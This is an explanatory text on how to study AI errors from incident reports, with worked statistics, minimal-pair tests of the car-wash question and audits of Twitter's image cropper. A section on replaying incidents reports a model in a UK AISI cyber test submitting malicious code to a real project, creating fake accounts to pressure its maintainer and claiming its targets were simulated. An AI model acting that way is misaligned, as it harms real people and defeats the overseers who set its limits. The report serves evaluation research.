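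The number of errors per entry varies. One entry from the summer covers reports that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, and each crash has its own entry. Counting entries as errors would therefore give the robots two errors and the moderation system one.

Roughly half of the 148 new entries fall into groups such as scams, political manipulation and synthetic sexual images. In most of these cases the software did what somebody asked, and the harm came from the request. The 18 entries about robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and the 19 about failures in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, are better starting points for studying learned proxies, though many of those also have other causes.

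The OECD page notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A share is better than a bare total, but the right denominator is the number of times people used the systems, not the number of news stories. The share of news falls whenever companies announce more products, even if every existing product makes as many errors as before.

### YouTube Regrets

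Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tried to collect errors more systematically. From July 2020 to May 2021, it asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report any YouTube video they regretted watching. According to *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people volunteered, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. The reported videos included misinformation, violence and hate speech.

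The best-known result is that 71 percent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. This is weak evidence against the recommender, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations produced more than 70 percent of the time people spent watching. We would therefore expect about 70 percent of regrets to involve recommended videos even if the recommender were no worse than any other route to a video.

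Mozilla's more useful finding is that volunteers were 40 percent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This compares rates, so it accounts for how many videos of each kind people watched. But it doesn't show that the recommender caused the difference. People who search for a video have some idea of what they will get, so they may regret fewer of their choices however good the recommendations are.

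The people who reported were also self-selected. More than 95 percent of the volunteers sent nothing. They may have seen nothing they regretted, forgotten about the extension, or decided that a report wasn't worth the trouble. People who agree to help Mozilla investigate YouTube are probably more suspicious of it than the average viewer. A regret is a viewer's judgement, so the count includes both videos that broke YouTube's rules and videos that were merely unpleasant.

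The reports are much better evidence about what the recommender could do. Where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43.6 percent of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to it. Such recommendations don't fit the simplest account of the system, that it offers more of what somebody has already watched. It may have learned to favour videos popular with everyone, which would explain them, but the reports don't prove that it did.

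### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety monitors have lacked the same denominator for much longer. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and monitors often don't know how many people took the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration warns users of its public database that the reports can't show how often a side effect occurs.

Monitors therefore check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. They usually measure this with the *reporting odds ratio*, which can be applied to any collection of reports with consistent categories. The numbers here are invented.

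| | Reports of invented citations | Reports of other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 140 |
| All other assistants | 200 | 1,800 |

reporting odds ratio = (60 / 140) / (200 / 1,800) ≈ 3.9

The odds that a report about assistant A concerns an invented citation are nearly four times the odds for the other assistants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.8 to 5.4. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.35, and its margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, or about 0.34. The interval for the logarithm therefore runs from about 1.01 to 1.69, and raising *e* to those powers gives the interval for the ratio. Drug monitors commonly look into a combination of drug and reaction if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

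The ratio removes two kinds of bias. If assistant A has ten times as many users, or users who complain ten times as readily, both numbers in its row become ten times larger and the ratio stays the same. If people report invented citations more readily than other errors, whichever assistant they use, both numbers in that column grow by the same factor and the ratio again stays the same. In the caption example, the ratio would therefore remove the effect of funniness from a comparison between two apps, as long as the users of both apps found the same things funny.

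But the ratio measures the mix of errors rather than their rate. If assistant A becomes five times worse at everything, its reports rise to 300 citation errors and 700 other errors, and the ratio is still 3.9. If its developer instead halves the other errors from 140 to 70, the ratio rises to 7.7, and the assistant seems to have got worse with citations even though it makes as many citation errors as before.

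The ratio also fails when publicity affects reports of one error in one product. Suppose a newspaper reports on assistant A's invented citations, and twice as many of its users then report them. The 60 becomes 120 and the ratio is again 7.7, though the assistant hasn't changed. Duplicates can distort the ratio just as much. If 40 of the original 60 reports came from people reposting one screenshot, removing the copies leaves only 20 and lowers the ratio to about 1.3, with an interval that includes 1. The original interval allowed for chance but not for people copying one another.

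In the AI Incident Database, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence from May to July are about Kosovo, while hardly any entries on other subjects are. A reporting odds ratio would flag political manipulation in Kosovo as an extraordinary signal, mainly because an editor went looking for it. A high ratio is a reason to investigate further, starting with how the reports were collected.

### Where denominators come from

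The developer's usage logs would supply the denominator directly, but outsiders rarely see them. One alternative is *data donation*, in which users give researchers a record of everything a system showed them, including outputs that nobody would bother to report. Some donors install an extension that records these outputs as they browse. Others request a copy of their personal data from the company and pass it on, since European law entitles them to a copy.

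Mozilla took this approach in its follow-up to the Regrets report, *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It collected about 568 million video recommendations from 22,722 people and tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons stopped unwanted recommendations. The extension randomly assigned people to different buttons, with a control group whose clicks sent no feedback to YouTube. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent. Mozilla could not have calculated either percentage from complaints alone, though complaints could have shown that the buttons sometimes fail.

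With complete records, the absence of an error helps estimate its rate. If an error has not occurred on *n* independent occasions, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, roughly the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. So if donors contribute 30,000 answers and none contains the error, it probably affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers of that kind. The estimate applies only to people like the donors, who may be younger, more technical or more worried about the product than other users. Somebody also has to check the answers, since any error that goes unrecognised will be counted as a correct answer.

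Researchers can also get data through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. It covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask the company directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data they need a regulator's approval, which they have been able to apply for since 29 October 2025.

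A researcher consults the company's published overview of the data it holds, then applies through an EU portal. The regulator in the country where the company has its European base (Ireland for many large platforms) decides whether to approve the application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.

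The Commission's rules give examples of data that researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw, data about recommendations and the results of experiments on new features. An investigator of misfires needs almost exactly this data. For example, an experiment that withheld an offer from a random group of shoppers would show whether offering a second toilet seat makes sense. However, the research must concern *systemic risks* in the EU, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights, or a company's measures against them, so a study of toilet seat offers would not qualify.

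The procedure is also slow for software that changes every few weeks. By the time the data arrives, the version that made the error may be gone, so researchers should request stored records from the relevant dates rather than access to the current system. They also cannot count on platforms to cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Many AI products fall outside Article 40 because they are not part of a designated platform or search engine.

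### Google Photos after 2015

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos had sorted pictures of him and a Black friend into an album labelled "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot, and Google apologised and promised to fix the problem. The screenshot showed that the app could make this error, but not how often it mislabelled Black people or whether it did so more often than competing apps. Several causes were plausible, including too few photographs of people with dark skin in the training data and poor handling of dim light.

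Google confirmed that it had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, so the small number of later reports of this error does not show that it had retrained the model successfully. In January 2018, WIRED tested the app with more than 40,000 pictures, including many of animals. The app easily found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 and found that the app still could not find gorillas in a collection that contained them.

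Google blocked the "gorilla" label with a hand-written rule applied to the model's output, so the app could not label anyone a gorilla, whatever the model had learned. Eight years without another such error were therefore equally likely whether Google had fixed the model or left it unchanged. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the absence of new errors is not evidence about whether the model improved.

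The rule replaced an offensive error with one that hardly anybody would notice. Someone who photographs gorillas at a zoo and can't find the pictures later is likely to blame their own search, and would have little to show in a screenshot. The journalists discovered the block because they chose pictures they knew contained gorillas and checked what was missing. Only Google could find out whether the model had improved, because that required switching the label back on and testing the model on photographs of people.

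## Testing a suspected cue by changing one fact: the car-wash question

The journalists who tested Google Photos chose their own pictures. An investigator can go further by changing one fact at a time. Researchers did this in unusual detail with a question that spread online in February 2026. A Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although he needed to bring the car to wash it there.

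Opper, a company that gives its customers access to many AI models, then put the question to more models. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 models answered "walk" at the first attempt. Only five answered correctly across repeated trials, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). The popular explanation was that a short distance triggers the answer "walk", whatever the trip is for.

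Other explanations fit the error too. The models might recommend walking at any distance, perhaps because so much writing praises exercise. They might not have learned that a car wash needs the car, or they might answer as if the car were already there. These explanations predict different answers to questions that Kévin didn't ask. A model that always recommends walking should still do so for a car wash 10 kilometres away. So should one that answers as if the car were already there, because the user would have no car to drive. A model that hasn't learned what a car wash needs should give the same answer as it would for a trip to get coffee. If the answer depends on distance, it should change from "walk" to "drive" as the car wash gets further away.

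Early evidence suggested that the wrong answers did not come from ignorance. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away, and the model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. That follow-up question gives away most of the answer. But in about a tenth of all the wrong answers Jo collected, the model mentioned unprompted that the car needed to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

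### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues tested the distance directly on seven *open-weight* models, whose learned numbers anyone can download. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and someone who runs the model on their own computer can read these probabilities. The team asked the question, added a marker for the final answer, and calculated

score = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive")

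A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At zero the two are equally likely, and at 2.3 "walk" is about ten times as likely.

The team calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, averaging several wordings at each. Driving is the right answer at every distance. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If a model's answer depends on whether the car has to be there, its car-wash score should stay flat and below zero at every distance. If the answer depends mainly on distance and only partly on that requirement, the car-wash score should fall as the coffee score does, but from a lower starting point.

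None of the seven models produced the flat line. The table orders them by how far their car-wash score was below their coffee score, averaged over all distances.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance with "drive" for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
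| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |

Six models changed from "walk" to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so they don't answer "walk" at every distance or treat the car as already there. They also don't treat the car wash like a coffee shop, because the requirement lowered every model's score, though not enough to outweigh a short distance.

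GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only model that got the original question right, even though the need to have the car there shifted its score less than it shifted the scores of four models that got the question wrong. It answered "drive" because it barely favours walking in the first place, even for coffee 10 metres away, so its correct answer alone doesn't show that it noticed the problem. If Qwen3-4B had started from the same coffee score, its much larger shift would have made it far more certain that the owner should drive.

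If this account is right, GPT-OSS-120B should fail wherever the requirement moves its score less. The team also asked about replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The average shift there was only −0.5, and the model favoured walking at 10 metres, as predicted. It also had the lowest accuracy, 70.6 percent, of 14 models tested on a broader set of 142 written questions with an unstated requirement. It scored 31.7 percent on the questions where something has to be physically present, as with the car wash.

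Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but for some models it varies with distance. Qwen3-8B's two scores differ by 8.8 at 10 metres but by 4.9 on average. They also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car-wash and coffee curves, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The lack of a flat line is better evidence. A more serious limitation is that the models had to answer in one word without writing anything first, so the method measures a first inclination. Some of them might have accounted for the car if they had been free to reason.

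The sweep shows that the answer depends on distance, which the viral screenshots could not show. It doesn't identify what in the training caused this dependence, and Li and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal states.

### Removing the requirement

To find out whether a model's answer depends on the requirement that the car be at the car wash, an investigator has to remove that requirement and leave everything else alone. For example, the owner might be going there to buy a gift card. A model whose answer depended on the requirement should now answer "walk", while one that has merely learned that "drive" is the safe answer to such questions will still answer "drive". The original question can't distinguish the two models because both answer "drive".

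Good minimal pairs are hard to write. In an earlier benchmark, Li and colleagues turned a question about washing the car before a road trip into one about buying a gift card for a friend's birthday. That changed the occasion and the question's length as well as the requirement. When the team audited 100 such rewrites, they found only four that were close enough to the originals.

They then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions differ by a few words at most. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", which matters because a couch is too heavy to carry home. Five people judged each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in both versions. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

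The team asked ten models each question seven times and calculated two figures. *p*A is the share of answers that choose the action the requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement applies. *p*R is the share that choose the same action after the requirement has gone. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

S = *p*A − *p*R

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive" has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a coin toss. Claude Opus 4.6 has a selectivity of 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816. It chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18 percent of the trials where it didn't.

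| | *p*A | *p*R | S | Rank by *p*A | Rank by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | | |

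An ordinary test, with only questions where the requirement applies, would give Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score and first place. When both versions count equally, its accuracy is (1 + S) / 2, or 90.8 percent, and it comes fourth. The exact order at the top is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals for selectivity overlap, at 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The human figure is also inflated, because the team had discarded the questions on which people disagreed.

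Claude Opus 4.6's errors were systematic. Its usual answer followed the requirement in both versions of 19 of the 100 pairs, and there was no pair where it usually ignored the requirement in both. Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of mistake. Its usual answer followed the requirement in both versions of 39 pairs and ignored it in both versions of 19.

Correct answers therefore need explaining as much as errors do. A chatbot may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, but it may also give cautious answers about all errands, or tend not to recommend walking. An investigator can't distinguish these explanations by examining only wrong answers.

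Collections of public errors also miss cases where a model acts on a requirement that isn't there, because these errors don't give people anything funny to post. For example, someone might follow a chatbot's advice and drive 50 metres to buy a gift card when they could have walked. On CORE-100, all ten models made this kind of mistake more often than they overlooked a real requirement, but anyone who had seen only the screenshots would conclude that language models pay too little attention to unstated requirements.

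The models did, however, often fail on questions like the one in the screenshots. Where something had to be physically present, they chose correctly in only 73 percent of trials, compared with 92 to nearly 100 percent for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop's opening hours. GPT-5.4 was correct in 47 percent of these physical-presence trials. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average. There are just 16 pairs of this kind, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling.

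Selectivity also weights the two mistakes equally, though a user might consider one worse. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to a car wash without the car wastes the whole trip. A developer could reasonably prefer a model that makes the first mistake. Selectivity measures whether the answer follows the requirement, so a model with a lower score may still give more useful advice.

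### Instructions that seemed to fix the error

Soon after the question spread, people looked for instructions that would make models answer it correctly. Jo tried STAR, a job interview technique, which required the model to describe, in order, the situation, task, action and result. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "drive" in 17 of 20 trials, up from none. Giving it details about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced only 6 correct answers. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful STAR trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

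The improvement did not carry over to a real product. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials when STAR was the main instruction. Jo then put STAR inside the system prompt of an interview-coaching service, which is more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The service's prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made it commit to an answer before reasoning. One response began by recommending walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Testing a bare model may therefore reveal little about a product built on it, and vice versa.

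Jo asked only the version of the question in which the requirement applies, so an instruction that made the model answer "drive" to everything would have looked just as successful.

Li and colleagues checked for this by testing instructions on both versions. On their earlier benchmark, they told models to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal. The share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent, but the gain came from questions where the hidden requirement had been removed. On questions where the requirement applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent.

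On the 100 careful pairs, the team tried three instructions on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly raised selectivity, by 0.041, when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps or resources. That instruction most resembles STAR's step of naming the task. GPT-5.4's selectivity fell by 0.044 with the list of conditions. A further instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It hardly changed how often DeepSeek R1 was right when the requirement applied, but it made the model act on missing requirements far more often, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

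These results don't rule out a better instruction, because the team tried only one wording of each and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on questions where the requirement applied. Those models could still have improved on the other questions, but mostly didn't.

The marking can mislead in the same way as the instructions. Li and colleagues had a language model grade answers and told it which hidden requirement each pair was about. In the versions without the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the same grader was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. An investigator who uses a model to mark a minimal pair should therefore not tell it what the pair is meant to test.

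### Benchmarks made from questions that models fail

Other researchers have turned the car-wash question into larger tests. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that seem to call for a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8 percent of cases, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 8.8 percent.

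These scores are low partly by design. Wu and colleagues tested each draft on a strong model, kept the drafts it failed, and rewrote the others to hide the problem better. They acknowledge that the benchmark exposes weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. A collection of screenshots has the same limitation, but the benchmark gives every model the same requests.

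SaliTrap also contains only impossible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The team claims that simple instructions largely correct the fault. Telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible raised their scores substantially, but the models may have become more inclined to object rather than better at recognising impossible tasks. Adding a possible version of each request, such as carrying water in a ladle, would distinguish between these explanations.

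Wu and colleagues also argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took responses in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, then asked again, either revealing the problem or asking a plain factual question about it. All four models they tested answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. This result is less impressive because the models had already mentioned the problem once. The experiment leaves out the responses in which a model noticed nothing, which made up 29 to 60 percent of all responses, depending on the model.

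Models scored lower on benchmark requests that contained more numbers, which gives some support to the idea that numbers distract them. But those requests may also differ in other ways. A stronger test would add irrelevant numbers to the same request, one at a time.

### Repeating the question and varying its details

A minimal pair can mislead if the model's answer depends on incidental wording. Suppose a chatbot answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying a gift card. The answer may depend on whether the car has to be there, or the words "gift card" may have changed it for an unrelated reason. Repeating each question shows how much the answer varies by chance, but only rewording the questions can show whether the wording matters.

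*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in the newest models. The Google team began with elementary mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions that test the same skills. They kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong and at least three of four people could answer the original version. This left 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so those models' own failures had little influence on the selection.

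Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the team calculated the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
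| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, its chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent. The actual figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. An error like that is easier to study than an occasional slip, since it will still be there when one fact changes.

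When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family, it usually made errors on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly all six times, even though all four tested the same skill with different names, order or layout. Different models also tended to fail the same variant, as 15 of the 18 models did in one family about spatial relationships. So a detail that nobody meant to test can decide the answer, and an investigator who writes only one pair could easily mistake its effect for that of the suspected cue. Writing several pairs with different wordings makes this mistake much less likely.

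In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed a detail that the team had changed. The car-wash question could now produce the same error, because a model trained on text about the viral version may have learned that the answer is "drive" and would then give that answer to someone who only wants a gift card.

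### How newer models answer the car-wash question

Models from spring 2026 mostly get the original question right. When Opper put it to a panel of six, including GPT-5.4, all six ended up choosing "drive", though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only after reading the other models' arguments. In another Opper panel, which used a reworded question, GPT-5.4 recommended the five-minute walk, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended driving. These are single votes, but GPT-5.4's change of answer is consistent with its low score on similar questions in CORE-100.

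Publicity may explain some of the correct answers. A response from a model called Sonar Pro, published by Opper, included the explanation that the car had to be there, but also a remark that most AI models fail "this 'car wash test'". The model had evidently found discussions of the question. Its answer is therefore not evidence of how it handles unstated requirements, though it might have answered correctly without those discussions.

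As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the exact question on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. They very probably answer "drive", given how their predecessors did. The closest measurement comes from the reasoning and language questions in Humanity's First Exam, which cover common sense and the practical intent behind a request. The chance of 16 correct answers, based on only 18 families, was 88.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 83.7 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 83.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

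Asking these models the viral question would tell us very little now, so it would be better to use questions of the same form that have attracted less attention. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore, and whether someone returning a rental car across the street should walk or drive. The eight models in that study, some of them already old, averaged 40 percent on questions of this type. Each question would need a matching version that doesn't require the vehicle, such as going to the dock to pay a bill. An investigator could then vary the distance in both versions, repeat every question, and calculate selectivity as before.

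### Replaying a real incident

Replaying an incident in a simulation can help test the reasons a model gives for its behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The test allowed internet access. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

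In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this reasoning for the institute by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reached the same conclusion, and its justifications were invalid.

The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against its stated reason, since it should have held back in those situations if it attacked only because it believed nobody real was involved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direct question may prompt more careful reasoning than a long task does, and the model may have believed something different during the task. The researchers found similar results in models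 from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

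## When public errors and audits disagree: Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo previews seemed to choose white faces over Black ones. Others complained that previews of women often showed their bodies and cut off their heads. Users, the company and a team of outside researchers all tested the system that cropped the previews. Their results differ widely, in one case by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they chose different pictures.

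### How the cropper worked

Twitter's timeline had room for only part of a large photo. Until January 2018 the site looked for faces when deciding which part to show. It then switched to a model that estimates *saliency*, the extent to which people tend to look at each part of a picture. The model learned this from three public collections of eye-tracking data, which record where people's eyes rested as they looked at images. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's own audit, describe the procedure:

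1. The software divides the picture into a grid, and the model gives each grid point a score.
2. The point with the highest score becomes the focal point.
3. If the left and right halves of the picture have nearly the same scores, the software crops around the middle of the picture.
4. Otherwise it trims either the height or the width to get the required shape, keeping the focal point inside the crop and as central as the picture's edges allow.

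Twitter wanted its crops to show the most important part of a picture, and it deliberately used where people look as a proxy for importance. The complaints were about the cues the model had learned to use to predict where people look.

### What users tried

The posts began by accident when Colin Madland, a Canadian student, tried to show that Zoom had trouble recognising a Black colleague's face. He posted a picture of the two of them, and Twitter's mobile preview showed only Madland. It still showed him after he reversed the picture, as Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) recounts. Dantley Davis, a Twitter executive, wondered whether facial hair was the reason.

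About a day later the programmer Tony Arcieri posted a picture roughly 600 pixels wide and 3,000 high. It had portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, at opposite ends, with enough white space between them that no preview could include both. The preview showed McConnell. Arcieri and other users then altered the picture, and PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports the results.

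| Change to the picture | Face in the preview |
|---|---|
| Swap the positions of the two men | McConnell |
| Make the red tie blue | McConnell |
| Add more Obamas and remove the white space | McConnell |
| Invert all the colours | Obama |
| Use a photo of Obama with a higher-contrast smile | Obama |

The first two changes come close to minimal pairs, and they rule out position and tie colour as the explanation for this picture. Inverting the colours is much harder to interpret. It makes Obama's skin lighter than McConnell's, but it also turns the white space black and changes the rest of the picture, so the result fits a preference for light skin and a preference for some kind of contrast equally well. The photo with the different smile suggests that race alone didn't decide the crop, since it still showed Obama. But it may also have differed from the first photo in lighting or angle, and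 either could have mattered more than the smile.

Another user posted two photos of Michael Jackson, and the preview showed the one in which his skin was lighter. An automated account then distorted the picture until almost nothing human was recognisable. The preview still showed the area where the lighter face had been, so the crop of that picture probably didn't depend on facial features.

Vinay Prabhu, a machine learning researcher, posted 92 pairs of portraits and counted which face the preview showed. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection with standardised lighting, positions and expressions. Gizmodo reported that the preview showed the Black face in 52 of the pairs, and called this surprising. It gave more weight to the many informal examples that pointed the other way, although those examples were heavily selected.

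Prabhu's test was also too small to settle the question. Twitter later estimated that the crop fell on the white face in 54 percent of pairs. If that is the true figure, a test with 92 pairs has only about a 12 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 50 percent. Twitter's original checks may have had the same problem. In reply to the posts, Twitter said it had found no evidence of racial or gender bias in tests before launch, but according to a WIRED report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, those tests used a few hundred images or fewer. Twitter conceded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it should have published its method at the time.

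### The company's audit

Yee and colleagues collected photos of celebrities through Wikidata, a public database, and used its labels to form groups of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairs of groups, they drew one random photo from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which photo contained the focal point, repeating this 10,000 times. If the model treated the groups equally, each group in a pair would get about half of the focal points.

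| Comparison | Share of focal points in the first group's photos |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

Users were therefore right about the direction of the racial difference, but it was far smaller than the viral posts suggested. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), people had also reported that the previews chose men over women, but the audit found a preference for women.

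The margin of error on these figures is about one percentage point, but it covers only random variation in how the photos were paired. The smallest group had 213 photos, so each appeared in about 47 of the 10,000 pairings. With a different set of celebrities, the 52 percent for white men could easily have been below 50.

The team then ran two variations. In one, they scaled all the photos to the same height, keeping their proportions, and the results barely changed. In the other, the model scored each photo alone, and the team then compared the highest scores. Women still outscored men, but Black men now outscored white men, and white women's advantage over Black women shrank.

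The reversal among men contradicts the simplest explanation, that the model gives white faces higher scores wherever they appear. A point's score depends partly on the rest of the picture, so joining two photos can change the scores in both. The small advantage of white men appeared only in the joined pictures. Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast may play a part, but they call such explanations speculative. When two photos had different heights, the team filled the gap with black, which is one possible source of contrast because light skin stands out more than dark skin against black. Repeating the pairings with white padding would test this.

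Of the explanations in the audit, only two had an experiment of their own:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The photos differed in size | Tested: scaling them made no clear difference |
| Joining the photos changed the scores | Tested: scoring them separately changed the results for race but not for gender |
| The model responds to contrast | Proposed: the team did not vary contrast by itself |
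| Taking only the highest score magnifies small differences | Follows from how the rule works, but the team did not measure the size of the effect |

### What happens when only the top score counts

Yee and colleagues call the last of these effects *argmax bias*, after the mathematical term for the input that produces the highest value. Suppose a photo shows two people whose highest scores are 0.503 and 0.497. Although the scores are nearly equal, the crop will centre on the first person every time someone posts the photo. If the software chose between the two at random in proportion to their scores, the first person would get the crop only 50.3 percent of the time.

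The same thing happens across many photos. If every face in one group scored slightly higher than every face in another, the first group would win all the pairings, however small the gap. Real scores vary from photo to photo, and this variation keeps the results closer to 50 percent. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then

share won by the first group = Φ(*d* / √2)

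where *d* is the gap between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A share of 54 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations, and 63.5 percent to about 0.49. Two groups whose scores overlap almost completely can therefore get noticeably different shares of the previews.

Yee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a group photo of AI researchers whose faces have nearly equal scores. They also think that when the preview of a popular photo always shows the same person, viewers come to see that person as the one who matters. This is plausible, but they leave testing it to later studies.

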